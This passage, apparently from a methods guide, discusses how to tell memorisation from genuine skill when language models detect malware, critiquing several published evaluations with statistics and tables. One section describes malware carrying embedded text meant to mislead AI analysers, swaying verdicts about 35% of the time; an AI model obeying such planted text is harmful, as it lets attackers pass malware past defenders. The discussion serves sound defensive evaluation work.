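Separating a jump from a slope takes a lot of data. Estimating c as precisely as the simple gap takes about four times as many samples if they are spread evenly across two adjoining periods of equal length. A buffer between the periods increases the number needed, because the equation then projects the trend across months with no samples. Monthly scores are also noisy. With 40 malicious samples a month and a recall of 94%, the standard error of each score is almost four points. Pendlebury and colleagues had about 350 malicious apps a month, which would reduce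 the error to 1.3 points.

Scores are unlikely to change sharply at the cutoff, because coverage of a new malware family builds up over months. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* tried buffers of every width from zero to 360 days and found no sharp change in the models' forecasts. Repeating the malware analysis with several buffers is an easy check. If a gap appears with a buffer of 90 days but not 60 or 120, it is probably due to a few unusual samples.

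### Testing many things at once

A thorough evaluator may compare the periods separately for each model, file type and large malware family. At the 5% level, 20 independent comparisons have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result even if there are no real differences. Someone who reports only the significant result could easily present a chance difference as evidence of memorisation.

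Two standard corrections deal with this. Holm's method limits the chance of making even one false claim. It puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first failure. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference.) The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made, and is less strict. For five comparisons, the two can give quite different answers:

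| p-value | Holm's limit | Significant | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes | 0.01 | Yes |
| 0.012 | 0.0125 | Yes | 0.02 | Yes |
| 0.030 | 0.017 | No | 0.03 | Yes |
| 0.040 | 0.025 | No | 0.04 | Yes |
| 0.200 | 0.050 | No | 0.05 | No |

Dekoninck and colleagues used Benjamini–Hochberg to screen their reference models, where a few false alarms would do little harm. Holm's method is better for a published claim that a particular model has memorised a particular family. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both and applies them to every pair of models, so that users can't correct only for the comparisons they choose to report. In a malware test, the evaluator can avoid the same problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the gap on old families, and labelling the rest exploratory.

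## When old and new scores are similar: the Trident test

*Trident* (May 2026) contains the most substantial published comparison of this kind. Its detection system caught 94.2% of malware from 2019 and 2020 and 93.9% of malware from 2026. The team concluded that data leakage doesn't explain the system's success. The result is good evidence that memorisation didn't greatly raise the score on older malware, but several things besides the date changed between the two tests.

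### How the detector works

Conventional detectors have trouble with behaviour reports because the reports vary so much in length and structure. The *Trident* team had Gemini 3 Pro turn them into detection rules instead:

1. Gemini reads the behaviour report of a file known to be malware, picks out the behaviours that distinguish it from harmless software, and writes a rule for each. A rule is a short search through a report, for example for traffic to a particular internet address.
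2. The team checks the rules on other files and throws out about 38% of them, including those that flag too many benign files.
3. An algorithm groups rules with similar names, because Gemini often writes nearly the same rule for different files. Each group counts only once.
4. A new file that matches no rule counts as benign, and one that matches rules from more than six groups counts as malware. For anything in between, Gemini reads the report and decides.

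The rules reduced false alarms. When Gemini alone judged every BODMAS report, it caught 96% of the malware but wrongly flagged almost 9% of the benign files. The rules, with Gemini reviewing the uncertain cases, caught about 94% of the malware and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the benign files.

The complete system also includes a decision-tree detector, which uses features of the file such as its size and the functions it imports. The system combines the results from the tree, the rules and Gemini by majority vote. This lowered the false positive rate to less than 0.1% in 11 of the 12 test months. However, the comparison with 2026 malware is about the rules, not the complete system.

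### The test on malware from 2026

In the original test, Gemini wrote rules from BODMAS malware first seen up to the end of September 2019, and the team tested those rules on files from the following 12 months. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025, by which time all the test files had been public for more than four years.

To guard against leakage, the team gave Gemini no web search or other tools and told it to judge each file from its behaviour report. They also read several dozen of its answers and found no sign that it had memorised the labels of particular files. Gemini did recognise some benign programs, such as an installer for Print2Flash, but the installer's report included a welcome message with the program's name.

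Reading a model's answers can't rule out memorisation, because the model can use what it remembers without mentioning it. The team therefore collected malware first seen in 2026 from MalwareBazaar. They took files from 520 families in turn, so that no family would dominate. A newer version of Gemini wrote new rules from 4,307 of these files, and the team tested the rules on 589 others.

| | BODMAS test | 2026 test |
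|---|---|---|
| Test malware first seen | October 2019 to September 2020 | 2026 |
| Distance from the January 2025 cutoff | More than four years before | At least 11 months after |
| Choice of malware | At random each month from a company's collection | In turn from 520 families |
| Model | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Malicious test files | About 45,700 | 589 |
| Benign test files | From the same months | None |
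| Recall | 94.2% | 93.9% |

The figure of 45,700 is an estimate. *BODMAS* lists 52,552 malicious files for the 12 test months, and the *Trident* team had behaviour reports for 87% of the malware in the whole dataset.

### Why a large bonus is unlikely

If the rules had worked on BODMAS mainly because Gemini remembered the malware, recall should have fallen sharply on files it could not have read about. If recall without memorisation were 84%, a result of 93.9% on 589 files would be more than six standard errors above that figure, which chance can't plausibly explain.

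The earliest of the new files appeared a comfortable 11 months after the cutoff and several weeks after the release of Gemini 3 Pro. The one small doubt concerns Gemini 3.1 Pro. It came out in February 2026, so the final stages of its training could have overlapped with the first few weeks of the test period, but vendors would have had little time to write about those files. The two sets of rules also came from similar amounts of malware, since BODMAS contains 4,741 malicious files from before October 2019.

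Another reason to doubt a large bonus is that memory can help only a little with this method. The instructions for writing rules already identify the file as malware, so remembering its label adds nothing. Gemini could still use memory to write rules that fit later variants of a family, if it had read about them, or to recognise a family when it reviews an uncertain file.

The test is less sensitive to memorisation because most of what goes into the rules comes from the reports. Gemini may have memorised a lot about BODMAS and gained little from it. Comparing Gemini's direct verdicts on the two sets, without any rules, would better show how much it remembers. Testing the rules was still the right way to check the team's claim that leakage doesn't explain why the rules work.

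### How close the two recalls are

A recall of 93.9% on 589 files means that the system detected 553 of them. Two more detections would have brought it level with BODMAS. Treating every file as independent, the uncertainty is

standard error of the gap = √(0.942 × 0.058 / 45,700 + 0.939 × 0.061 / 589) = 0.0099, or 0.99 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in recall runs from 2.2 points lower on the newer malware to 1.6 points higher. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the 589 newer files, so adding more of the older BODMAS files would barely narrow the interval.

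An equivalence test uses the 90% interval, which runs from 1.9 points lower to 1.3 points higher. The result passes with a margin of three points but fails with a margin of one. It also passes with a margin of two, but only by a tenth of a point, and that pass depends on the files being independent.

The files aren't independent, particularly in BODMAS. Yang and colleagues mention a burst of 2,491 files from a single family, sfone, in May and June 2020, about a quarter of all the malware in those two months. With an average of about 79 test files per family and the within-family correlation of 0.3 assumed earlier, the 45,700 files would count as only about 1,900 independent ones. The 90% interval would then extend to 2.1 points lower, and the result would fail the two-point test. Three points is the smallest whole-number margin that the data clearly support.

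Recall also varied from month to month within BODMAS. Combining the paper's monthly miss rates for families that were in the training data and families that weren't gives a recall of 92.7% in March 2020 and 95.9% in June. The difference between BODMAS and 2026 is much smaller than this normal monthly variation. With that much variation, a test on malware from a different part of 2026 could easily have come out a point higher or lower.

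### What changed besides the date

A gap of 0.3 points rules out a larger memorisation bonus only if the two sets are about equally difficult for the system, and they might not be, for several reasons.

The most obvious difference is how the malware was chosen. Yang and colleagues drew BODMAS at random from a security company's collection, so common families have the most influence on the score. In the 2026 set, a rare family counts about as much as a common one. This could make the newer set harder, because the rules for most families came from only about eight files. If so, 93.9% is a better result than it looks, and the argument against memorisation is stronger.

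But choosing by family could also make the set easier, because it requires every file to have a family name and so leaves out malware that nobody has managed to classify. With little extra work, the team could check the effect of the sampling by drawing BODMAS test files from each family in turn and recalculating recall with the existing rules.

The change of model probably favours the newer set. On 26 March 2026, Google discontinued the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro that had written the BODMAS rules, according to Google Cloud's documentation page *Gemini 3 Pro*. The paper's reference to MalwareBazaar has an access date of 17 August, so the original model was probably no longer available for the new test. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) describes the replacement as based on Gemini 3 Pro, but much better on a range of reasoning benchmarks and more capable in cybersecurity.

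A better model might write better rules and make fewer mistakes on uncertain files. If the upgrade raised recall by two points, it could have hidden a two-point loss from not having read about the malware. Having Gemini 3.1 Pro write a new set of rules for BODMAS would solve this, because the same model would then handle both periods.

The behaviour reports may differ in quality too. The team found that most of the BODMAS malware the rules had missed had very short reports, and a rule can't match behaviour that isn't in the report. Some of these programs had probably detected the sandbox and done nothing suspicious, while others had crashed. If fewer of the 2026 files crashed or did nothing suspicious, for instance because their servers were still online when the sandbox ran them, the newer set would be easier for reasons unrelated to memorisation. Comparing report lengths in the two sets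 would show whether this is a serious concern.

### Recall without false positives

The 2026 test contains no benign files from that year, so it gives no false positive rate. This matters because in *Trident* a small change in recall can come with a very large change in false positives. On BODMAS, using Gemini alone instead of rules with review raised recall by only two points but made false positives almost 18 times as common. If memorisation had raised recall on the older files by a point or two, slightly more permissive rules in 2026 could have offset the loss of that advantage and left recall unchanged.

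The new rules could be more permissive even with the same threshold of six groups. Malware from 520 families probably produces a wide variety of rules, and having more groups gives a file more chances to match more than six. The grouping is also sensitive to its settings. In one check on malware from October 2019, using a single rule from each group, raising the minimum group size from six to eight rules cut recall from 93% to 32%.

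The team screened the 2026 rules for false positives only on BODMAS's benign files, which date from 2007 to 2020. Suppose Gemini wrote a rule that looks for a connection to an online service that Windows began using in 2023. No benign file from 2020 or earlier would match it, so the rule would pass the screening. It might still match most malware and most harmless programs from 2026.

Screening new rules on old benign files violates the second *TESSERACT* constraint, that malware and benign software must come from the same period. When Kan and colleagues broke this constraint in their Android experiments, Drebin's F1 fell from 0.47 to 0.30, but the F1 of DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features, rose slightly from 0.36 to 0.37. The size and direction of the error therefore depend on the detector.

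In *Trident*'s case, rules that match modern software in general would raise recall. The instructions partly guard against this by asking Gemini for behaviours that set malware apart, and one bad rule isn't enough to classify a file as malware. But Gemini still writes some rules that are too broad. The team found several that were meant to detect random file names but accepted any name of five to ten lowercase letters, which includes gibberish like "qjfkhj" but also the ordinary name "olepro". Running a few hundred harmless programs released in 2026 in the same sandboxes would show how often the new rules wrongly match harmless software.

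### New rules for new malware

The rules in the 2026 test came from malware of the same year, so the test doesn't show that rules written in 2019 would catch malware from 2026, or that the 2026 rules will still work in 2027. The evidence on how rules age comes from the BODMAS months. The table shows the share of malware that the rules with Gemini's review and the decision tree each missed in four of those months. Old families are those in the training data, which ended in September 2019.

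| Month | Rules, old families | Rules, new families | Tree, old families | Tree, new families | New families' share of malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2019 | 5.4% | 24.1% | 3.6% | 50.3% | 3.4% |
| March 2020 | 6.7% | 23.8% | 4.2% | 24.4% | 3.6% |
| July 2020 | 6.9% | 5.2% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| September 2020 | 3.4% | 16.8% | 15.3% | 27.0% | 15.1% |

The tree missed less than 5% of the malware from old families in every month up to June 2020, but between 11% and 15% from July to September, probably because the newer variants no longer looked like the files it had trained on. The rules showed no similar rise, missing between 3% and 7% of the malware from old families in every month of the year. The team attributes this to the fact that malware writers can easily change a file's size or contents, often by accident, but rarely invent a new way to hide a file or survive a restart.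 The complete system had about the same recall as a decision tree that the team retrained every month on newly labelled files.

The October figures show how little an average can reveal about new families. The rules missed almost a quarter of the malware from these families, but the overall share of missed malware was

0.9659 × 5.42% + 0.0341 × 24.14% = 6.06%

If the rules had done as well on new families as on old ones, they would have missed 5.42% of files overall. Missing one new-family file in four, instead of one in 18, therefore lowered overall recall by only 0.6 points. A test with 589 files could not detect a loss that small.

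New families were easier to detect in July 2020, when they made up 23% of the malware. The rules missed fewer of them than of the old families that month. Yang and colleagues had found a similar pattern with their own decision tree, which missed 43.0% of malware from new families in October 2019 but only 6.8% in July 2020. The decision tree was not trained on threat reports, so the change must be due to the malware itself.

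These families were new to the rules but not to Gemini, whose training data could include four years of reports about them. In October 2019, the rules with Gemini's review had a miss rate on new-family malware 26 percentage points lower than the tree's. The team attributes this advantage to behaviour changing more slowly than files, but some of it could come from Gemini recognising the families when it reviewed uncertain cases.

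The 2026 recall is inconclusive. The training set had an average of eight files for each of the 520 families, so most families in the test set probably had relatives in the training set. If so, the fairest comparison is with recall on old families in BODMAS, which averaged 94.7% across the 12 months. This widens the gap from 0.3 points to 0.8, and the newer recall could plausibly be up to 2.7 points lower. The difference is still small, but it would fail an equivalence test with a two-point margin.

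One of the paper's examples shows that family names can be misleading. The decision tree gave a file from the Fynloski family, which first appears in BODMAS in January 2020, a score of 0.36, where 1 means certainly malware, and passed it as benign. The rules caught it because it behaved like malware from three older families, including DarkKomet. But Fynloski and DarkKomet are different vendors' names for the same remote-access tool, DarkComet. The family therefore wasn't new, though the example still shows that the rules can recognise a variant that the tree misses. Yang and colleagues took most of their family labels from antivirus verdicts, so there may be other cases like this.

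### How many of the 2026 families are new

The 2026 files are newer than Gemini's cutoff, but many of their families are not. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* ranks malware families by the number of distinct files submitted to its analysis service. AsyncRAT came first in the first half of 2026, with 59,507 files. Five of the top ten families had also been in the top ten a year earlier, and DarkComet still appears in the figures. MalwareBazaar's *Statistics* page for November 2026 suggests a similar mix in the source that *Trident* used, with long-established families such as AgentTesla, Formbook and RemcosRAT appearing alongside newer ones such as RevStealer.

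Taking files from each family in turn stops AsyncRAT from filling the test set, but it doesn't make the other families new. Most of the 520 families were probably known before January 2025, so the 2026 test belongs mainly in the grid's cell for newer samples of old families. The test shows that the system doesn't need to have seen a particular file. It is much weaker evidence about whether Gemini benefits from having read about the family, since Gemini could benefit from that in both periods.

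Separate results for families first described after the cutoff would help, although there might be very few such files. If these families made up the same share as new families did in October 2019, they would account for about 20 of the 589 test files, and a model that missed a quarter of those files would miss five.

### How similar scores can mislead

The *Trident* test illustrates problems that can affect any comparison across dates. A model that depends on memorisation can still get matching scores on old and new malware, for several reasons.

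In the gap equation, a difference in difficulty can cancel out the memorisation bonus. The newer set might be easier because it has fuller behaviour reports, or because it contains only malware that scanners recognised immediately. A stronger model or more permissive rules in the second test would have the same effect. Running a control detector on both sets can reveal some of these differences, but not the effect of a change in the language model.

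Old and new scores can also be similar because both are close to 100%. A model that detects 98% of archived malware by analysis can gain at most two points from memorisation. Easy test sets therefore make memorisation look unimportant.

The ceiling can be well below 100%. In *Trident*, most missed files had nearly empty reports, and memorised information is of little use when the report contains nothing to recognise. If about 5% of the files in each period have empty reports, recall will be close to 95% in both, with or without memorisation. Evaluators can score files with adequate reports separately, or choose a harder task, such as describing what the malware does, where memorisation can improve the score more.

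If the samples are small, old and new scores can be similar even when a model does worse on newer malware. With 100 malicious files in each period and a recall of 94%, the 95% interval extends 6.6 points on either side of the observed gap in recall, so a model that loses six points on newer malware could easily appear to lose one or none. Small groups within a large test have the same problem, as the new families in BODMAS show.

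Finally, the model may have prior information about both sets, so that the bonus is part of both scores and disappears from the gap:

gap = bonus on archived samples − bonus on newer samples + difference in difficulty

If prior information raises a model's score by five points on both the older and the newer malware, comparing the two scores won't reveal it. The most common cause is old families in the newer set, because a report from 2022 can help a model with a variant from 2026. Even when the families are new, late training data and web searches during the test can give the model information about them. The evaluator has to remove prior information from the newer set, by using new families and blocking lookups, before similar scores can count as evidence of generalisation.

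## When newer samples score lower

In published tests, detectors that never read a threat report have scored much lower on newer malware than on older malware. An equally large drop in a language model's score may therefore have a cause other than memorisation, even though it seems to suggest that the model was relying on memory.

### A 16-point drop on decompiled programs

In *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) tested whether language models can recognise malware from decompiled code. They used Ghidra, a free decompiler, to turn Windows programs into C code, then gave the models that code and asked for a verdict of true or false. The prompt contained no worked examples.

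The older files date from 2017 and came with a textbook, *Malware Data Science*. The newer set had 120 malicious files from MalwareBazaar and 28 benign ones, all from 2025. For comparison, Chawla and Prasad trained XGBoost, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, on static features of 1,200 of the textbook's files. They tested XGBoost on both sets, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only language model they tested on the newer one.

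| Test files | Detector | Malicious / benign files | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 355 / 364 | 80.1% | 83.5% | 74.4% | 14.3% |
| 2017 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 240 / 308 | 62.2% | 55.1% | 73.8% | 46.8% |
| 2017 | Codestral | 234 / 169 | 58.1% | 61.9% | 72.2% | 61.5% |
| 2017 | Llama 3.3 70B | 240 / 330 | 48.1% | 44.0% | 85.0% | 78.8% |
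| 2017 | XGBoost | Not given | 98.5% | 95.6% | 100% | Not given |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 / 28 | 64.2% | 94.7% | 59.2% | 14.3% |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fine-tuned | 120 / 28 | 83.1% | 94.4% | 84.2% | 21.4% |
| 2025 | XGBoost | 120 / 28 | 74.3% | 81.5% | 88.3% | 85.7% |

Decompiled code is long; one 187 KB backdoor became about 2.5 MB of text. Each model could be tested only on programs that fitted its input limit, so the number of older files varies between models. The four language models' scores on the 2017 files are therefore not strictly comparable.

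XGBoost's last row needs a correction. According to the paper's counts for the newer set, XGBoost wrongly flagged four of the 28 benign files and correctly cleared 24, which would give an accuracy of 87.8%. The reported accuracy and precision fit only if those two counts are swapped, so that XGBoost wrongly flagged 24.

### Why memorisation isn't the only explanation

Gemini's accuracy fell by 15.9 points, but about half of that comes from the mixture of files. Gemini was better at clearing benign files than at catching malware, and the share of malware rose from 49% to 81%. If the 2025 set had had the same mixture as the 2017 set, Gemini's accuracy would have been

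0.494 × 59.2% + 0.506 × 85.7% = 72.6%

Recall doesn't depend on the mixture, and it fell by 15.2 points, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 25, so Gemini missed a larger share of the newer malware. But the older malware was all backdoors, whereas the newer samples came from 49 families, the most common being LummaStealer with 24 files and XWorm with 12. Gemini may simply be better at recognising backdoors than programs that steal passwords or mine cryptocurrency.

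Chawla and Prasad also deliberately made the newer benign files difficult by choosing system drivers and other low-level tools, which work closely with the operating system, as malware often does. This can't explain the fall in recall, but it makes the two false positive rates hard to compare. Gemini's rate was 14.3% on both sets, but the newer set had only 28 benign files, so the true rate there could be from about 6% to 31%.

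The XGBoost control doesn't establish whether Gemini memorised the older samples either. XGBoost's recall fell by 11.7 points, 3.5 points less than Gemini's, so a difference-in-differences estimate of Gemini's memorisation bonus is 3.5 points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −8 to 15, even if XGBoost's perfect score on the older files is treated as exact. Using accuracy instead of recall gives an estimate of −8.3 points, because XGBoost lost 24.2 points of accuracy and Gemini lost 15.9. XGBoost also flags almost every benign file, which makes it a poor guide to how hard the malware was to detect.

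The fine-tuned model gives better evidence of why the newer samples scored lower. Chawla and Prasad trained Gemini further on 200 of the textbook's files, half malicious and half benign, and its recall on the 2025 malware rose from 59.2% to 84.2%. The textbook's files date from 2017, so they can't have taught it anything about those particular samples. The extra training must have made it better at the task or more likely to flag files, and it did flag two more of the benign ones. Since recall rose by 25 points without any information about the newer malware, the 15-point fall could have a cause other than a lack of that information.

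The newer malware was also partly familiar, since 11 of the files belonged to the long-established families AsyncRAT and AgentTesla. The result is a useful warning that a score on a textbook dataset may not carry over to current malware, but it is very weak evidence that Gemini had memorised the textbook's files.

### How far drift alone can go

In *MALGUARD*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on malicious Python packages, with no threat reports in the training data. They collected 9,664 malicious packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public library from which Python programmers install code. They trained several detectors on packages from 2021 and 2022, then tested them on equal numbers of malicious and benign packages from later years.

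Four of the detectors were conventional classifiers, which used features such as whether a package opens network connections or starts other programs. Only the fifth, EA4MP, was based on a language model. It fine-tunes BERT, a small model that Google released in 2018, on sequences of actions in the code.

| Detector | Recall, 2021–22 | Recall, 2023 | Recall, 2024 | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
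| XGBoost | 80.3% | 59.0% | 53.4% | 26.9 points |
| Random forest | 82.0% | 59.3% | 52.1% | 29.9 points |
| Support vector machine | 80.3% | 49.2% | 51.0% | 29.3 points |
| Multilayer perceptron | 80.6% | 62.1% | 57.1% | 23.5 points |
| EA4MP | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.5% | 20.2 points |

The conventional classifiers were not trained on public text, so their falls of 23 to 30 points are concept drift. EA4MP's fall is also drift, since its language model, BERT, is older than all the packages and the team fine-tuned it only on those from the first two years. Its precision also fell, from 94.7% to 72.7%, so it was not simply flagging fewer packages. An evaluator who saw only the last row, and knew only that EA4MP used a language model, might easily have attributed the 20-point drop to memorisation.

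Gao and colleagues' random split mixed the years together, which hid these differences. XGBoost's recall was 98.4% and EA4MP's was 95.4%. They also tested GPT-3.5-turbo in that experiment, on 300 malicious and 300 benign packages, and it caught 99.3% of the malicious ones. They left it out of the comparison by year because they couldn't fine-tune it themselves. But it needed no training, so they could still have scored it separately on packages from each year.

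Android malware can drift even further. In tests by Haque and colleagues, LightGBM, a conventional detector, had an F1 of about 97% on apps from the years it had trained on, but averaged 58% on apps from 2016 and 2017. This shows that malware can change enough in a year or two to lower scores by more than memorisation could plausibly raise them. An evaluator can't use these figures to predict how much a language model's score should fall, though, because a model that hasn't trained on labelled samples has no particular year from which to measure drift.

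### Two languages, two different answers

*MalTotal* (2026) describes a system that extracts suspicious parts of source code and has a language model judge them. The paper compares packages from before and after the models' cutoffs. The older packages all came out before May 2024. The newer ones were 260 malicious packages released after January 2025, half in Python and half in JavaScript.

| Model | Language | Recall, older | Recall, newer | Fall | 95% interval |
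|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | Python | 96.9% | 92.6% | 4.3 points | −0.2 to 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | JavaScript | 88.9% | 92.5% | −3.6 points | −8.2 to 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Python | 97.0% | 91.0% | 6.0 points | 1.0 to 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | JavaScript | 91.9% | 90.4% | 1.5 points | −3.6 to 6.6 |

The intervals treat every package as independent. The developers suggest that data leakage may have slightly raised scores on the older packages. That is possible, and GPT-4o's six-point fall on Python is hard to explain by chance alone. But DeepSeek-V3 scored higher on the newer JavaScript packages, and memorisation should have helped with older packages in both languages. The older and newer packages also came from different collections, so one could contain more packages of a type that is easy for the models.

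GPT-4o's training cutoff is October 2023, but packages from the following six months counted as older even though the model probably hadn't trained on them. This makes any effect of memorisation harder to detect. The biggest problem with the comparison is that it has no control. The developers tested conventional detectors on the older packages but not on the 260 newer ones, so nobody can tell whether the newer Python packages were simply harder.

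The form of the question can also affect whether scores fall on newer samples. Zhang and colleagues, who removed a decline by rewording programming problems, ran a similar experiment on dated scientific papers. When they blanked out words in the abstracts, three models scored 0.7 to 2.3 points lower at filling them in for papers published after the models' cutoffs. When a language model turned theorems from the same collection into multi-step problems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the later papers.

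A drop in scores only on questions close to published wording is better evidence of memorisation than a drop on every task. In a malware test, naming the family or completing a known file path is closer to the wording of a vendor's report than explaining an unfamiliar function is.

### Newer code or private code

Researchers who use language models to find vulnerabilities, the programming mistakes that attackers exploit, face the same problem. In *Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?*, presented at the software-engineering conference ASE in 2025, Dozono, Engesser and colleagues tried to measure it by comparing public code with private code and by splitting the public cases by date.

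The public set contained 100 known vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects. The private set contained 35 from Teamscale, a commercial product whose 1.7 million lines of code had never been published. Five models received the files that programmers later changed to fix each vulnerability and had to name the faulty methods (named blocks of code) in those files. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one method that the fix had changed.

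The team split the public vulnerabilities by the year each received its official record. Of these, 81 were from before 2023 and 19 were from 2023 or later. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Knowledge cutoff | Public code | Private code | Public, before 2023 | Public, 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
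| GPT-4o | October 2023 | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | November 2023 | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| o3-mini | October 2023 | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.44 |

F1 was about 0.2 lower on private code, and the difference was statistically significant on at least one measure for four of the five models. In the split by date, F1 averaged 0.13 lower on the newer samples, and the difference was significant for only GPT-4o and o3-mini. The team ran 15 significance tests for each comparison. After Holm's correction, five of the results for private code remain significant, all of them for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, but none of the results for the split by date do.

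The comparison with private code is more informative because it creates a much larger difference in what the models could have trained on. Teamscale's code, its vulnerabilities and their fixes had all stayed inside the company. But a vulnerability recorded in 2023 may have been in public code for years, so the models could have trained on the faulty code before anyone reported the fault. Dozono and colleagues give this as one reason for the weak result. Another is that programmers now write much new code with AI assistants, which could make it resemble the code the models were trained on.

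Most of the newer vulnerabilities may have been archived before the models' cutoffs. Every cutoff falls in October 2023 or later, but 18 of the 19 newer vulnerabilities have records from 2023. All 18 predate the cutoffs of the two Claude models, which are in 2024, and any recorded before October 2023 also predate the cutoffs of the other three models. With only 19 cases, a single vulnerability also changes recall by more than five percentage points.

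All the private code came from one product and one team, and Teamscale's vulnerabilities may just be harder to find. Of these, 71% concerned access control (who may reach which files or functions), compared with 46% in the public set. This difference isn't the main cause of the lower scores, because F1 fell by an average of 27 points within access control alone. However, GPT-4o did slightly better on the private set's ten injection flaws, which let an attacker slip commands into a program, than on the public ones. The study therefore shows that public benchmarks can overstate how well a model will do on a company's own code, but not how much of the difference is due to memorisation.

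Malware researchers could use the same idea while still taking dates into account. A security company with unpublished samples from 2022 could compare them with published samples of the same types from the same year. Both groups would be equally old, so drift could not explain a difference in scores between them.

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026), a later study of vulnerabilities, found no advantage for older cases, but its scores were too close to chance to show much of one. It tested models on 628 samples of Linux code from before 2025 and 206 from 2025, half of them vulnerable and half already fixed. The best model scored 52.1% at telling vulnerable code from fixed code, where guessing would score 50%. A model that barely beats chance on the older samples can't fall much on the newer ones, so low scores can hide memorisation, just as scores close to 100%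 can.

### Malware written with language models in mind

Some malware authors now include text intended to mislead any AI system that analyses the file, which makes newer malware harder for language models in particular. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes 84 such samples, from four families, that the security group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. In Talos's tests, the most effective attempts swayed the result in the attacker's favour about 35% of the time.

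Such text could lower a language model's recall on newer malware while leaving a conventional control almost unaffected. An evaluator would expect the same pattern from memorisation, and subtracting the control's change would not remove the error.

The effect on a typical test should be small, because 84 samples are few compared with the tens of thousands that services receive from a single common family. It could be larger in a test that takes the same number of files from each family. If four of 40 families carried such text, and it worked 35% of the time on files the model would otherwise have caught, recall would drop by 3.5 points. The text must be readable to influence a model, so evaluators can search for it, count the affected files in both periods and report recall with and without them.

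### Matching the pattern to an explanation

When a model scores lower only on new families, the evaluator has to consider how hard those families are for any detector. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) trained LightGBM on three months of BODMAS data and tested it on each later month. The model caught 97% to 99% of malware from families in its training data, but 70% to 96% of malware from other families.

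*EMBER2024* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 3.2 million files and reports a similar weakness in a LightGBM detector. The detector's area under the precision–recall curve (1 is perfect) was 0.997 on files from the 12 weeks after its training period, but 0.899 on 2,709 files from 75 new families. Part of that drop occurred because the new-family files were mixed with 303,000 benign ones, and precision falls when malware is rare. Even so, neither detector was trained on threat reports, so a language model that does worse on new families wasn't necessarily relying on reports about the old ones.

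Studies of Android malware often find the opposite pattern, in which the control's score falls but the language model's holds steady. *Moirae* (2026) uses language models to judge apps from what they display and do while running. On apps from 2017 to 2021, a conventional detector's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 61.5%, while Moirae's stayed between about 87% and 92%. As with MARD, every app was years older than the language models.

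Moirae's recall still dropped to about 77% in 2021, which its developers attribute to samples whose malicious behaviour never started during the test runs. Evaluators can judge whether a drop like this is unusual by first measuring how much recall differs between two periods before the cutoff. If it differs by ten points, a ten-point fall after the cutoff is not unusual.

The table applies only if the evaluator has run the model and the control on the same files and the differences are too large to be due to chance.

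| Pattern on newer samples | What it may mean | What would help to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Model falls, control holds | The model had memorised archived samples, or something made the newer files harder for language models alone, such as longer inputs or text aimed at AI analysis | Give the control the same text as the model, and score files with misleading text separately |
| Both fall | The newer malware is harder or has drifted. Memorisation may add to this if the model falls further than the control. In the test by Karbab it fell less | Compare the two falls, with an interval for the difference |
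| Neither falls | A large memorisation bonus is unlikely, but a small one is possible, as is prior information about both sets. *Trident* comes closest to this pattern, though it had no control on the 2026 files | Use new families and a harder task |
| Control falls, model holds | The model copes better with drift, or it has read about both periods, as may be true of *Moirae* | Check that the newer samples really come after the model's cutoff |
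| Only new families fall, for the model | The model was using what it knew about old families, or the new families are harder | See whether the control falls on the same families |

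## Checks that look for memorisation directly

A gap between a model's scores on older and newer malware can have several causes, so an evaluator needs other evidence of whether the model is answering from memory. In some checks, the evaluator prompts the model for information it could know only from training. In others, the evaluator changes the evidence the model gets or uses programs that have never been public. All of these checks miss some kinds of memorisation, and several can indicate memorisation where there is none.

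### Asking the model to recite

Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 security papers for leakage and also tried to measure and detect it. They found it present or likely in 47 papers. In 27 of those they judged it only likely, a label they used, for example, when test data had been public before the model's cutoff. Ten of the 47 papers discussed the problem.

To see how much leakage can raise a score, they fine-tuned a small code model, CodeT5+, to recognise vulnerable functions in three public datasets. They then trained further copies with part of the test set mixed in. Leaking 20% of the test set raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11, and the score kept rising almost in proportion as they leaked more. This is roughly what one would expect if the model simply learned the leaked answers. For a model that starts at 0.6, that would add about

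0.2 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.08

The same leak could raise a malware detector's recall of 94% by at most 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 points. Exposure in the experiment was also unusually strong, because the models trained on the leaked functions and their labels for ten rounds, while a language model may train on a threat report only once.

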